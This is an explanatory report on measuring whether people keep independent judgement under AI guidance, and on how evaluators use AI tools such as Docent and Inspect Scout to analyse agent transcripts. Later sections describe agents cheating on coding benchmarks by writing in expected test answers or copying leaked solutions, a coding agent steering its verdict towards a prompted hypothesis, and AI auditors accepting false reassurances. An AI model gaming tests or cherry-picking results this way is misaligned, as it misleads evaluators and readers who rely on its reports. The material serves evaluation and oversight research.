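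**The effort of correcting** a suggestion discourages people from rejecting it. Half the participants in the annotation experiment had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They accepted more wrong figures than the other half, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% compared with 66%) and no different in the statistical model. The extra work reduced both *r* and *f* in the formula. Requiring analysts to write a reason for every override in a security console could therefore help or harm, depending on how often the software is right.

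Beck and colleagues report that **attitude to AI** was the strongest predictor in the annotation experiment, but they measured it for fewer than half the participants. In the aircraft experiment, neither trust in AI nor knowledge and experience of it predicted who followed wrong advice. Cadets and the public had almost the same average trust score, although the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. The tasks may explain the disagreement, because a general suspicion of AI could prompt someone to recheck a table of emissions but doesn't help them recognise a wing in a few seconds.

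Incentives have also produced conflicting results. In the annotation experiment, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect. In the film experiments, 10 cents per question led people to ask the AI less often and answer more accurately when its advice was available. One difference is that the film payment depended on every answer, while most annotators could expect to miss the bonus however hard they tried. Another is that annotators who didn't understand the emissions rules couldn't find the error by trying harder, whereas people who remembered the film only had to trust their memory.

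## How can one measure whether an operator kept independent judgement?

An operator keeps independent judgement if her conclusion depends on the evidence and not on which answer the software favoured. She can still take advice, since a suggestion from reliable software is a kind of evidence. Independence is hard to measure from the final record, which is the same whether she agreed after consideration or automatically.

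### What accuracy, overrides and self-reports leave out

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions. But an operator can match the software's accuracy by accepting every grade unread. Two operators can also be equally accurate while one misses attacks and the other suspends innocent employees.

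The override rate is no better on its own, since careful and careless operators can override equally often. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing it with the software's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its work. That argument holds only if the operator has handled enough cases. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 50 cases contain no errors, and a 5% chance that 300 contain none. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate also proves little, so it recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

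To answer a questionnaire about her independence, an operator would have to know what she would have concluded if the software had favoured the other answer, which she can't observe. In the farm trial, most of the analysts who repeated the agent's arguments never mentioned the agent. Raees and Papangelis add that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

### Signal detection theory

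Accuracy combines how well a person tells true cases from false ones and how much evidence she requires before saying yes. Signal detection theory measures these separately, as sensitivity (*d′*) and the response criterion (*c*).

The theory assumes that every case gives the operator an impression of some strength. Real attacks give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds of case overlap, so she needs a cut-off. She says "attack" when the impression is above it. Her hit rate *H* is the share of real attacks that she calls attacks, and her false alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless incidents that she calls attacks. Then

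*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z is the inverse normal function, which converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.84 for 20%. A *c* of 0 means that the cut-off lies halfway between the average harmless case and the average attack. A negative *c* means that she says yes on less evidence.

| | First operator | Second operator |
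|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy, half the cases real | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy, a tenth of the cases real | 80% | 72% |
| *d′* | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| *c* | 0 | −0.38 |

If half the cases are real attacks, the two operators are equally accurate. The second is slightly better at telling attacks from harmless incidents, but she also needs less evidence to call something an attack. With 100 attacks among 1,000 incidents, she catches 90 attacks and raises 270 false alarms, while the first operator catches 80 and raises 180.

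Whether that is a fault depends on the costs. The criterion that minimises the total harm is

*c* = ln(*r*) / *d′*

where *r* is the ratio of harmless cases to real ones, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. With nine harmless incidents for every attack, the second operator's criterion would be ideal if a missed attack did about 18 times as much harm as a false alarm.

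Researchers often call behaviour biased without giving participants enough information to work out the best decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find bias, and only 10 had given participants this information in at least one condition. Participants who don't know how common the true cases are have to guess, and it isn't bias if their guess differs from the actual rate.

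One can judge an operator's independence by comparing her decisions on the same kind of cases with and without guidance. If *d′* is the same but *c* is lower with guidance, she has become more willing to say yes without getting better at telling when she should.

The formulas need many cases. An operator who catches five attacks out of five has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of true cases. With this correction, a perfect record gets a lower score on a short test. Five out of five becomes a hit rate of 0.917 (z = 1.38), while fifty out of fifty becomes 0.990 (z = 2.33).

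### Support without a recommendation

Researchers have used these measures to compare software that recommends an answer with software that doesn't. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed hypothesis-driven support, also called evaluative AI, in which the operator chooses a hypothesis and the software gives her the evidence for and against it. The software may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. In the mail-forwarding case, the operator could ask for the evidence for and against "the employee set this up herself", then do the same for "an attacker controls the account".

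In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 members of the public to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The model was wrong for half of the twelve houses.

| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
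|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The group with evidence on every price also had the best Brier score, which is better when people are confident in their right answers and unsure of their wrong ones. The groups took about the same time.

This advantage depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model were right about 90% of houses and people responded in the same way, those who saw the prediction would choose correctly at least 74% of the time, and those who saw evidence on all three prices would do so at most 73% of the time. Hiding the recommendation also does not help when the evidence is misleading. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured the wrong price, and Le and colleagues report that all participants chose it.

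### The same accuracy with a lower criterion

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) set out to measure whether people required less evidence, which agreement rates don't show. They recruited 320 people in the UK through Prolific and analysed data from 290, with an average age of 42.

Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The puzzles contained red herrings. For example, a set might seem to contain a group of fish because it includes "bass" and "perch", when "bass" belongs with the musical instruments. Participants who said the theme was present also had to pick out the words that supported it. Each participant did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

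Benk and Miller generated the AI help beforehand with GPT-4 and calibrated it to be right 70% of the time. They randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. The last column shows how each kind of help changed *c* compared with no AI.

| Condition | Help | Change in *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | – |
| Recommendation | The AI's yes or no | −0.19 (p = 0.002) |
| Recommendation and explanation | Also reasons and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 (p < 0.001) |
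| Recommendation and exploration | Also tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Hypothesis-driven | Evidence and uncertainty, no recommendation | −0.09 (p = 0.137) |

All three groups that saw a recommendation said yes more readily. The change was largest with the explanation, which designers often add to help people check the AI. Neither Brier scores nor sensitivity differed significantly between conditions. People in the hypothesis-driven group took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

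Sensitivity rose in every condition between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, and it rose most in the hypothesis-driven group. Over the same period, the criterion fell for people given a recommendation, with or without an explanation, but not for the control or hypothesis-driven groups.

The lower criterion, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", could make judgements better or worse. The control group was extremely cautious, with an estimated *c* of 1.16, although this estimate comes from a statistical model and the group's simple average may differ. If *d′* was 1, a person with that *c* would recognise only 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly accept 5% of those that weren't. Lowering *c* by 0.34 would raise these rates to 37% and 9%. That would be an improvement if half the themes were present and both mistakes were equally bad. In a criminal investigation, where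 a false match could put an innocent person in prison, the same change could make the judgements much worse.

The result also doesn't establish that participants changed how they weighed the words. In the same example, a person who kept her own cut-off but copied the AI on one puzzle in ten would lower her measured *c* by about 0.17, nearly as much as the plain recommendation did. Calculating the criterion separately for puzzles where the AI recommended yes and those where it recommended no would help explain the change, because someone using the advice sensibly should need less evidence to say yes in the first case and more in the second.

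The comparison between the two designs is also less decisive than the p-values suggest. The hypothesis-driven group did not differ significantly from the control group, but this doesn't mean it differed from the recommendation group. The hypothesis-driven and recommendation groups differ by 0.10, and the published standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.1 for that difference. The gap between hypothesis-driven support and a recommendation with an explanation is much clearer, at 0.25.

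Benk and Miller found that knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but not the criterion, and they conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. But the participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about the kind of puzzle used in the task. The finding also does not show whether a recommendation shifts knowledgeable people less. Testing the claim would require comparing the judgements of experts, such as working forensic examiners, with and without recommendations.

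### How effects change with experience

Twenty puzzles take about half an hour, while an operator may use the same console for years. She could learn when to distrust it, or she could stop checking. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 had examined how its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access to it. The median trial had 28 decisions per person. (An AI tool did the first screening and data extraction, and a single researcher corrected 36 of its entries on repeated use, so the count is approximate.)

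They define four effects that a trial should estimate. Suppose a company divides its operators at random into four groups and compares their accuracy on day 30:

| Group | Correct on day 30 |
|---|---|
| Never had the software | 70% |
| Get it today for the first time | 80% |
| Have had it every day | 74% |
| Had it every day until today, when the company took it away | 65% |

The **immediate effect** is how much the software changes the performance of somebody who has never used it, here 80 − 70 = +10 points. The **habituation effect** is what earlier use adds or removes, 74 − 80 = −6. The sum of the two is the **global effect**, 74 − 70 = +4, which is the company's overall gain from using the software. The **skilling effect** is how much earlier use changes the operators' performance when the software is unavailable, 65 − 70 = −5. A negative value means that using the software has made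 them worse at working alone.

A trial that estimated only the global effect would show a small success. The company wouldn't learn that most of the initial benefit had disappeared, or that its operators would struggle during an outage. Even the habituation effect doesn't explain what went wrong. Operators may have started accepting every suggestion, or grown tired of them and begun to ignore them. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out. Measuring how often operators accept right and wrong suggestions would also help, since both rates tend to rise with over-reliance and fall with indifference.

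Different trial designs suit different questions:

| Design | Who gets the software | Best used for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | Each operator always or never | The global effect | Can't separate the first reaction from habit |
| Crossover | Each operator for part of the trial, in random order | Comparing operators with themselves when no effect lasts | Habits carry over into the period without it |
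| Randomised by case | Each operator on some cases, chosen at random | The effect of a suggestion when experience matters little | Operators get only part of the normal exposure |
| Stepped double wedge | Some always, some never, others starting or stopping at staggered times | All four effects | Needs many operators |

Randomising by case is practical for a small team, but it can give a misleading estimate of the effect of using the software on every case. Suppose the software is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and constant use eventually makes operators 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. This adds 12 points to their accuracy, because they copy more right answers than wrong ones. If they see suggestions on only half their cases, the habit develops half as far in Wang and Baiocchi's model, so the trial's estimate is eventually 6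 points too low. If operators instead grow tired of the software because of its mistakes, the estimate is too high.

The paper also proposes the stepped double wedge, which removes this distortion but adds random error. In its simulations of growing automation bias, this design needed more than about 175 operators to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising by case when habit had a strong effect, and more than about 3,700 when habit had a weak one. The median trial in the paper's review had 89 people. Most teams that want only the global effect would therefore do better with a simpler design, though a simpler design won't show them why that effect is changing.

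These methods all assume that the software stays the same during the trial. But a model that Microsoft retrains every week changes, and adaptive guidance adjusts to the operator being tested. Researchers can either freeze the software, or record its version and settings for every case and accept that they are measuring the operator and the software together.

### Auditing a working team

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with tests of whether people detect and override wrong outputs. A checklist is a cheap way for a company to confirm that its operators have had training and have a button to stop the system. The tests provide much better evidence, but they need specialist staff, their results may not carry over to other settings, and nobody knows how often to repeat them after a software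 update or a change of personnel.

A practical audit can combine four methods.

An auditor can keep the evidence fixed and randomise the order, the wording or the option that the software favours. If operators call 60% of incidents attacks when the summary contains "compromised account" and 45% when it contains "unusual sign-in", the difference is due to the wording or to chance. The method can also test other features, such as voice. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis, participants heard advice in either a human-like or a machine-like voice.

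This comparison detects influence on a group, but it can't identify which decisions the wording changed. It can show which version led to more correct answers only if somebody establishes what the correct answers were. It also misses the effect of anything both versions share, such as leaving out the same alert. An audit needs about 1,600 incidents per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points around a rate of 50%.

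If a test varies the presentation on live cases, some people will get the worse version. Comparing two wordings that the team considers equally fair poses little risk, but shuffling a useful queue could delay the response to a real attack. Having the software argue for a randomly chosen grade would be riskier still, so auditors should do that only on closed cases.

**Record a judgement before and after guidance.** Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before showing the advice. Suppose an operator does this for 1,000 incidents with two possible grades:

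| Her first answer | The software's answer | Incidents | Her final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 700 | Unchanged |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | Keeps the right answer in 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | Switches to the right answer in 180 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | Unchanged |

Only the 260 disagreements reveal how she responds to advice. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice are the same. She accepted 90% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate, which here gives a *d′* of 1.28 and a *c* of −0.64. (This *d′* measures how well she tells good advice from bad, not attacks from harmless incidents.)

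The software was right in 200 of the 260 disagreements. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally bad, the ideal criterion for her level of sensitivity is −0.94. So although she accepted half of the wrong advice, she should have accepted advice slightly more often, unless she could learn to recognise bad advice better.

The method misses any influence that came before the first answer. If the software grouped the alerts and ranked the queue, the operator's first answer already depends on those choices. Asking for an answer first may also make the operator think harder than usual, so the audit could overstate their independence on an ordinary shift. Rosbach and colleagues collected the two answers two weeks apart, but an operator can't wait that long during an attack. On live cases, the method adds a delay and some typing, which the team can limit by recording first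 answers for only a random sample. First answers are worthless as a measure of judgement if operators enter them as a formality.

An auditor can put incidents with known wrong grades into the queue and count how many the operator corrects. This is the most direct test of whether she would catch a mistake, because the auditor knows the right answer. The test should also include correct grades, since otherwise someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends regular tests without the software, which would show whether the operator is losing the ability to do the task alone.

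A handful of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often an operator catches mistakes. If she catches 15 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a plan to check this, but the AI model made no natural errors in the 140 drafts it wrote. People also tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, so a test in which a fifth of the grades are wrong may overstate how well someone would catch errors from software that is wrong once in 200 cases.

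This method carries the greatest risk on live cases. If the auditor changes the grade of a real attack to "false positive" and the operator accepts it, the attacker keeps their access. Replaying closed incidents is safer, as long as no action in the test can affect a real account. It still takes time from real work, and operators who discover the test may resent it or start looking for traps. The company must also remove the planted cases from its records before anyone uses those records to train the next model.

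**One way to measure independent judgement is to log what the software showed and what the operator opened.** The log can show that she accepted a grade after four seconds without opening any alerts, or that she never reached the second compromised account because it was on page three. It has to include the items the software left out or ranked low, or nobody can trace an error of omission. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time allowed for the decision, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs.

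An operator can open a page without reading it, and an experienced one may need only a few seconds to recognise a familiar false alarm. Logs also can't show what she would have opened without guidance, unless the company randomises who receives it. They are cheap to collect and don't alter the case, but they subject employees to close surveillance and can contain private data. If managers set targets based on them, operators will learn to click on everything.

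Logs are more useful when the company links them to later outcomes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording what kind of review each output received, how much AI helped with the review, how serious any defects were and when somebody found them. The company can also examine a random sample of cases in which the operator agreed with the software, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises. Reviewing only the overrides would miss any wrong grade that everyone accepted. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds a check on whether reviewers could change the outcome. An operator may judge every incident well and still have no influence if her override arrives after the software has acted.

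The methods are most informative when they are used together on the same cases. Suppose an operator accepts half of the planted "false positive" grades. If the log shows that she never opened the alerts, she needs time or a reason to look at them. If she opened them but her first answer was wrong, she may need training. If her first answer was right and she changed it after seeing the grade, more training in recognising attacks probably won't help, because she had already recognised the attack.

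## How does guidance affect investigations of AI systems, and can another AI check it?

An auditor can often read an operator's log and find out why she changed a grade. People who test AI agents also work from logs, but theirs are far longer. An agent works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the output. Evaluators call the record of one attempt a transcript.

The British government's AI Security Institute describes one set of its tests in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking exercises and produced 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. Even if just 1,000 were that long and each took six hours to read, one person would need more than three years of full-time work to read them.

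An agent's success rate doesn't explain its failures. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Failures like these are weak evidence that an agent couldn't do the task. To find out why agents failed, evaluators use AI to search, sort and summarise transcripts, so software guides their investigations too.

### From a question to a report in Docent

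Docent is a transcript analysis tool from Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The evaluator asks a question in plain words, and a coding agent such as Claude Code turns it into a program. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (June 2026) warns that coding agents can misread data, make unjustified assumptions or cherry-pick examples, and that the final output doesn't reveal these mistakes. An analysis plan therefore shows every step, so that a person can inspect the method as well as the answer.

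Transluce's demonstration looks for cheating on SWE-rebench, which tests whether agents can resolve recent issues in real software projects:

1. The evaluator asks Claude Code to score the agents' runs for possible cheating.
2. Claude Code writes a database query that selects 200 runs in which the agent solved its task.
3. Docent shows the plan, and the evaluator can review it before any model starts reading.
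4. A language model reads each run and judges how suspicious it is, following written instructions. It can cite the passages that support its judgement.

Later steps can group the judgements and turn them into a report. Each step involves a choice that can change the finding.

The query in the demonstration selects only successful runs, so it leaves out runs that cheated and still failed. If 20 of the 200 look suspicious, the evaluator has learned only that 10% of successes are suspect. Transluce's documentation page *Analysis Plans* contains a similar step named "Sample 100 transcripts", which takes the first 100 in order of identifier. That is a fair sample if the identifiers are random. If a project numbers its runs in the order it made them, the step returns the oldest 100, and the evaluator would miss cheating that began late in training.

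According to Transluce's *Reading Steps*, the reading model sees every message by default, but not metadata such as the score. Hiding the score can help, because a reader who knows that a run failed will look for a mistake. But if only the metadata records that the agent ran out of time, the reader gets a transcript that stops without explanation. A plan can also pass on only part of a transcript, such as the last five messages, so the reader will miss a mistake made at the start.

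Summaries and category names also affect the result. In the documentation's sample program, a small model writes one or two sentences about "any mistakes the agent made" in each transcript. A larger model then sorts those summaries into 5–10 categories without seeing the transcripts. If a server went down during a run but the summary reads "the agent failed to finish the installation", the larger model will probably classify the failure as the agent's fault. It will also tend to produce between five and ten categories whether there were two kinds of failure or thirty. The same group of transcripts could be labelled "poor time management", which implies that the agent was at fault, or "time limit too short", which implies that whoever set the limit was.

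Even the ranking of the categories depends on how the model groups the failures. Suppose 100 failures consist of 40 installation problems, 35 time-outs and 25 misread instructions. Installation problems are the largest category. If the model splits them into missing packages (16), wrong versions (14) and network errors (10), time-outs become the largest, and a developer who fixes the top category will fix time-outs instead of installation problems.

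Citations let the evaluator check a claim against its source, but Transluce notes that each step can cite only what it received directly. A report built on summaries therefore cites the summaries, and the evaluator has to go back through the plan to reach the transcripts. Citations also show only that supporting passages exist, so a claim can be accurately cited even when more passages contradict it than support it.

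An evaluator has to define a behaviour before measuring how common it is. Transluce describes refinement tools that turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed decision procedure for a model to apply. Suppose that in 200 runs, six agents wrote the expected test answers into their code and another 24 copied a solution left in the test environment by mistake. The rate of cheating is 3% if the definition covers only the six, and 15% if it covers all thirty. If the first examples the software finds are all of one kind, an evaluator who uses them to refine the definition may never consider the other kind.

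She can catch many of these problems by reading the plan, but she can also tell Docent to approve the reading steps automatically, an instruction that some of Transluce's sample prompts include. If she does, she can still read the plan afterwards, but by then she already has an answer.

### Scanners and human labels in Inspect Scout

Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout with the AI Security Institute. Evaluators use it to write scanners, small programs that read part of a transcript and return an answer, such as whether the agent refused the task. Some scanners search for words, while others ask a language model a question.

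The examples in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation show how much a scanner's details can matter. One searches an agent's messages for "password", "secret" and "token". It would flag an agent that mentions running out of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and miss one that writes "credentials". Another uses a model to judge whether a faulty test environment stopped the agent, and the model's reply is supposed to start with "Yes" or "No". If the reply starts with a symbol, the code records "no", so the scanner would miss a fault if the model put "Yes" in bold by typing asterisks around it. This example also leaves out system messages by default. These often contain the agent's rules, so a similar scanner for rule-breaking might run without them.

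These are teaching examples, and an evaluator can fix all three problems once she knows about them. She can find them by comparing a subset of the scanner's results with human labels before using the results. In the AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, this is the sixth of seven stages, after evaluators define their purpose, organise the transcripts, read some by hand, refine the question and design the scanner. The institute suggests using several annotators when the label is a matter of opinion, such as whether an output was harmful.

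The transcripts an evaluator chooses to check determine which of a scanner's errors she can find. Suppose a scanner flags 200 of 5,000 transcripts for cheating, is right about 180 of them, and misses 96 cheating runs among the 4,800 it didn't flag. An evaluator who checks 50 flagged transcripts will find that about 45 were flagged correctly and conclude that the scanner works well, although it has found only 65% of the cheating. If she also checks 50 unflagged transcripts, she still has a 36% chance of seeing no misses, because only 2% of them contain cheating.

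Labels can also lose their independence from the scanner they are meant to test. In Inspect Scout, people can label transcripts in the transcript view or in the view of scan results, and a person who labels a transcript beside the scanner's answer may anchor on that answer. NIST, the US standards institute, describes designing and validating a scanner as an iterative loop. After several rounds on the same labels, a scanner may fit those transcripts better than new ones, so the final test needs labels that nobody used to improve the scanner.

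### Why did the newer model score lower?

Transluce used Docent to investigate why OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, 2026) describes the benchmark as a set of hard command-line tasks for agents, with automatic tests to check the results.

The workflow in Transluce's documentation first selects the tasks on which the newer model did worse on average. A model then compares a failed run by the newer model with the older model's successful runs on the same task. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it can make chance differences look like a pattern. If two equally good models each made five attempts at 89 tasks, with an even chance of success on each attempt, the newer model would do worse on about 34 tasks by chance. A reader asked to explain those 34 results would find something to say about each. The workflow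 includes a partial safeguard, a check on whether avoiding the failure mattered to the older model's success.

Time-outs are one possible explanation for a lower score, and they show how far the path can change the conclusion. Suppose the newer model runs out of time in 49% of its runs and the older one in 29%. Each makes 1,000 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones, with these results:

| | Newer model | Older model |
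|---|---|---|
| Easy runs finished, out of 500 | 450 | 460 |
| Easy runs solved | 360 | 368 |
| Hard runs finished, out of 500 | 60 | 250 |
| Hard runs solved | 12 | 50 |
| Solved, share of all runs | 37.2% | 41.8% |
| Solved, share of finished runs | 72.9% | 58.9% |

An evaluator who counts every run will conclude that the older model is better. If she decides that a time-out doesn't test ability and drops the unfinished runs, the newer model leads by 14 points, but only because it finished so few hard tasks. Among finished runs, both models solved 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, so there is no difference between them at equal difficulty.

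These calculations don't show what would have happened with more time. If the unfinished runs had succeeded as often as finished runs of the same difficulty, both models would have scored 50%, and time-outs would explain the whole gap. But if the agents were stuck in a loop, more time would not have changed the scores.

Results for other models suggest that both the mix of tasks and the surrounding software matter. In *Terminal Bench 2.0*, simonw (2026) analysed 10,947 runs from the public leaderboard. Time-outs clustered in a few heavy tasks, such as compiling the game Doom for an unusual processor, where 109 of 123 attempts ran out of time. Leaving out unfinished runs would therefore remove mostly hard tasks, as in the example. The same model also timed out at very different rates depending on its harness, the program that connects it to the computer:

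| Harness for GPT-5.3-Codex | Timed out | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Droid | 6.5% | 77.3% |
| Simple-Codex | 20.2% | 75.6% |
| CodeBrain-1 | 7.9% | 70.5% |
| Mux | 6.5% | 68.5% |
| Terminus2 | 20.7% | 65.5% |

Simple-Codex timed out three times as often as Mux but scored seven points higher. The difference in how often two models time out is therefore a poor guide to how much of the gap in their scores the time-outs caused.

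The time limit may also be at fault. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, some of which had given valid solutions too little time or computing power to finish. A time-out also doesn't always mean failure. Harbor Hub, a site that stores benchmark runs, lists an attempt by GPT-5.4 that timed out after 35 minutes and still received full marks. Another attempt by the same model at the same task took under nine minutes.

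Before accepting time-outs as the explanation, a person should check a few things that the scores can't show:

- whether both models had the same harness, time limit and computing power;
- how the benchmark scored runs that timed out;
- which tasks timed out, and whether they were the same ones for both models;
- whether the agents were making progress when time ran out, which she can judge by reading some unfinished transcripts from each model.

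The best test is to rerun the unfinished tasks with far more time. Terminal-Bench describes using this method to set the time limits for version 4.0, which allows eight hours per task. Frontier models now rarely reach that limit.

After a rerun, the evaluator still has to decide what she wants to measure. Slowness is a real fault in the model for a developer who needs a fix quickly, but it's mostly a nuisance for an institute that wants to know what an agent could do if an attacker left it running all weekend.

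### The same estimates with a different verdict

An evaluator who can't check all this herself might ask another AI to repeat the analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) show how repeating it could confirm the calculations but miss the problem.

Two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5, tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as help for old or unemployed people. The data, which 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed to answer the same question, combine an international survey with figures about each country. Each agent carried out the full analysis 20 times under each of three prompts, without human help or memory of earlier runs.

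One prompt was neutral. Another told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. The third told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The table shows in how many runs the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
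|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The estimates changed far less than Claude Code's verdicts. The stated belief moved each agent's average estimate from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the belief. When the prompt asked for supporting results, the share of Claude Code's estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues treat this as essentially no change because the confidence intervals overlap. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a modest shift, but a modest shift can't explain the rise in supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%.

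Claude Code had done what the prompt asked. The risk is to a reader of the conclusion who doesn't know about the prompt. If that reader asked a second AI to rerun every regression, it would only confirm that the numbers were right.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the changed verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. A rule might require at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant before the agent declares support. Claude Code stated a rule in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral prompt, compared with 8 under the prompt to select supporting results.

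But missing rules seem to explain only a small part of the change, judging by the paper's own counts. With the neutral prompt, two of the nine runs without a rule ended in a verdict of support, and none of the eleven with a rule did. At those rates, an increase from nine to twelve runs without a rule would have raised the number of support verdicts from two to about three, but it rose to 18. Since only twelve runs lacked a rule, at least six of the eight that stated one must also have ended in support.

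A more likely problem is that the agent didn't apply its rule. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions under the selecting prompt quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral one. A written rule offers little protection unless somebody applies it to all the estimates, including those the agent left out of its conclusion.

Codex was more resistant, though perhaps not immune. When it was told to select supporting results, its share of significant positive estimates, which count against the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Steering would cause such a drop, but there were too few runs to distinguish it from chance. Alizadeh and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices.

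### AI auditors that trust reassurance

A second AI could also review the first system's report instead of starting again. *Trusting the Tool* tested something close to this in October 2026. Language models looked for security flaws in computer code and were given notes about it from another program, some of which the researchers had made false.

The study used pairs of functions (short sections of a program) from a public collection. Each pair contained a flawed version and a fixed version. In one condition, the notes on a flawed function falsely claimed that the code contained a safety check. In another, the notes on a fixed function falsely claimed that the check was missing. Each false note had a true counterpart about the same operation, and the model could have refuted the false note by reading the function. For example, one false note cited a line as checking a value when the line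 only ended the function.

False reassurances did more harm than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with falsely reassuring ones. In ten functions, it found the flaw with a true note but missed it with a false reassurance, and the opposite happened in only one. The model correctly cleared more of the fixed functions with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%), apparently because the alarm prompted it to look for the check, which it then found.

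To compare models, the researchers measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = shift towards "safe" after false reassurance − shift towards "vulnerable" after a false alarm

For deepseek-chat, the asymmetry score is about 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23, assuming every audit ended in a verdict. A score of 0 would mean the model followed both kinds of false note equally. Seven other models had an average asymmetry of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). The researchers fixed this test before collecting the data but published the registration only afterwards.

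Some models that seemed to resist false reassurance may not have been checking it. Qwen-plus found 87% of the flaws despite the false notes, but it cleared only 31% of the fixed functions when the notes were true, so it was calling most code vulnerable regardless of the evidence.

The same problem affects a comparison between models that received no notes. Without step-by-step reasoning, deepseek-chat found 45% of the flaws. A related model with reasoning found 78%, but it also raised more false alarms. Sensitivity (*d′*) was roughly 0.5 for both, while the response criterion (*c*) fell from about 0.4 to about −0.5 with reasoning. An evaluator who chose the reasoning model as a checker because it caught more flaws would mainly be getting a model that reports flaws more readily.

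The researchers then tried to make the models check the notes. In a small preliminary test, a checklist made the model less accurate. It judged both versions correctly in 10 of 30 pairs without any notes but in only five or six with the checklist, because it tended to call a function safe once it had worked through the list. In the main study, the best instruction was to treat reassurances as claims to verify. It initially raised accuracy under false reassurance by 18 points, but the gain did not recur on new functions.

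Moving the check into a separate step worked better. A model compared each note with the code in a separate call, and the auditor then saw which notes that model had refuted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring (p = 0.002) and did no harm when they were true. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

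The models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, and they examined short pieces of C and C++ code in isolation, so the numbers may not hold for another company's model reviewing a Docent report. But the result suggests a risk worth testing, which is that a reviewer might carefully check the claim that 20 runs cheated but accept the claim that the other 180 were clean without checking it.

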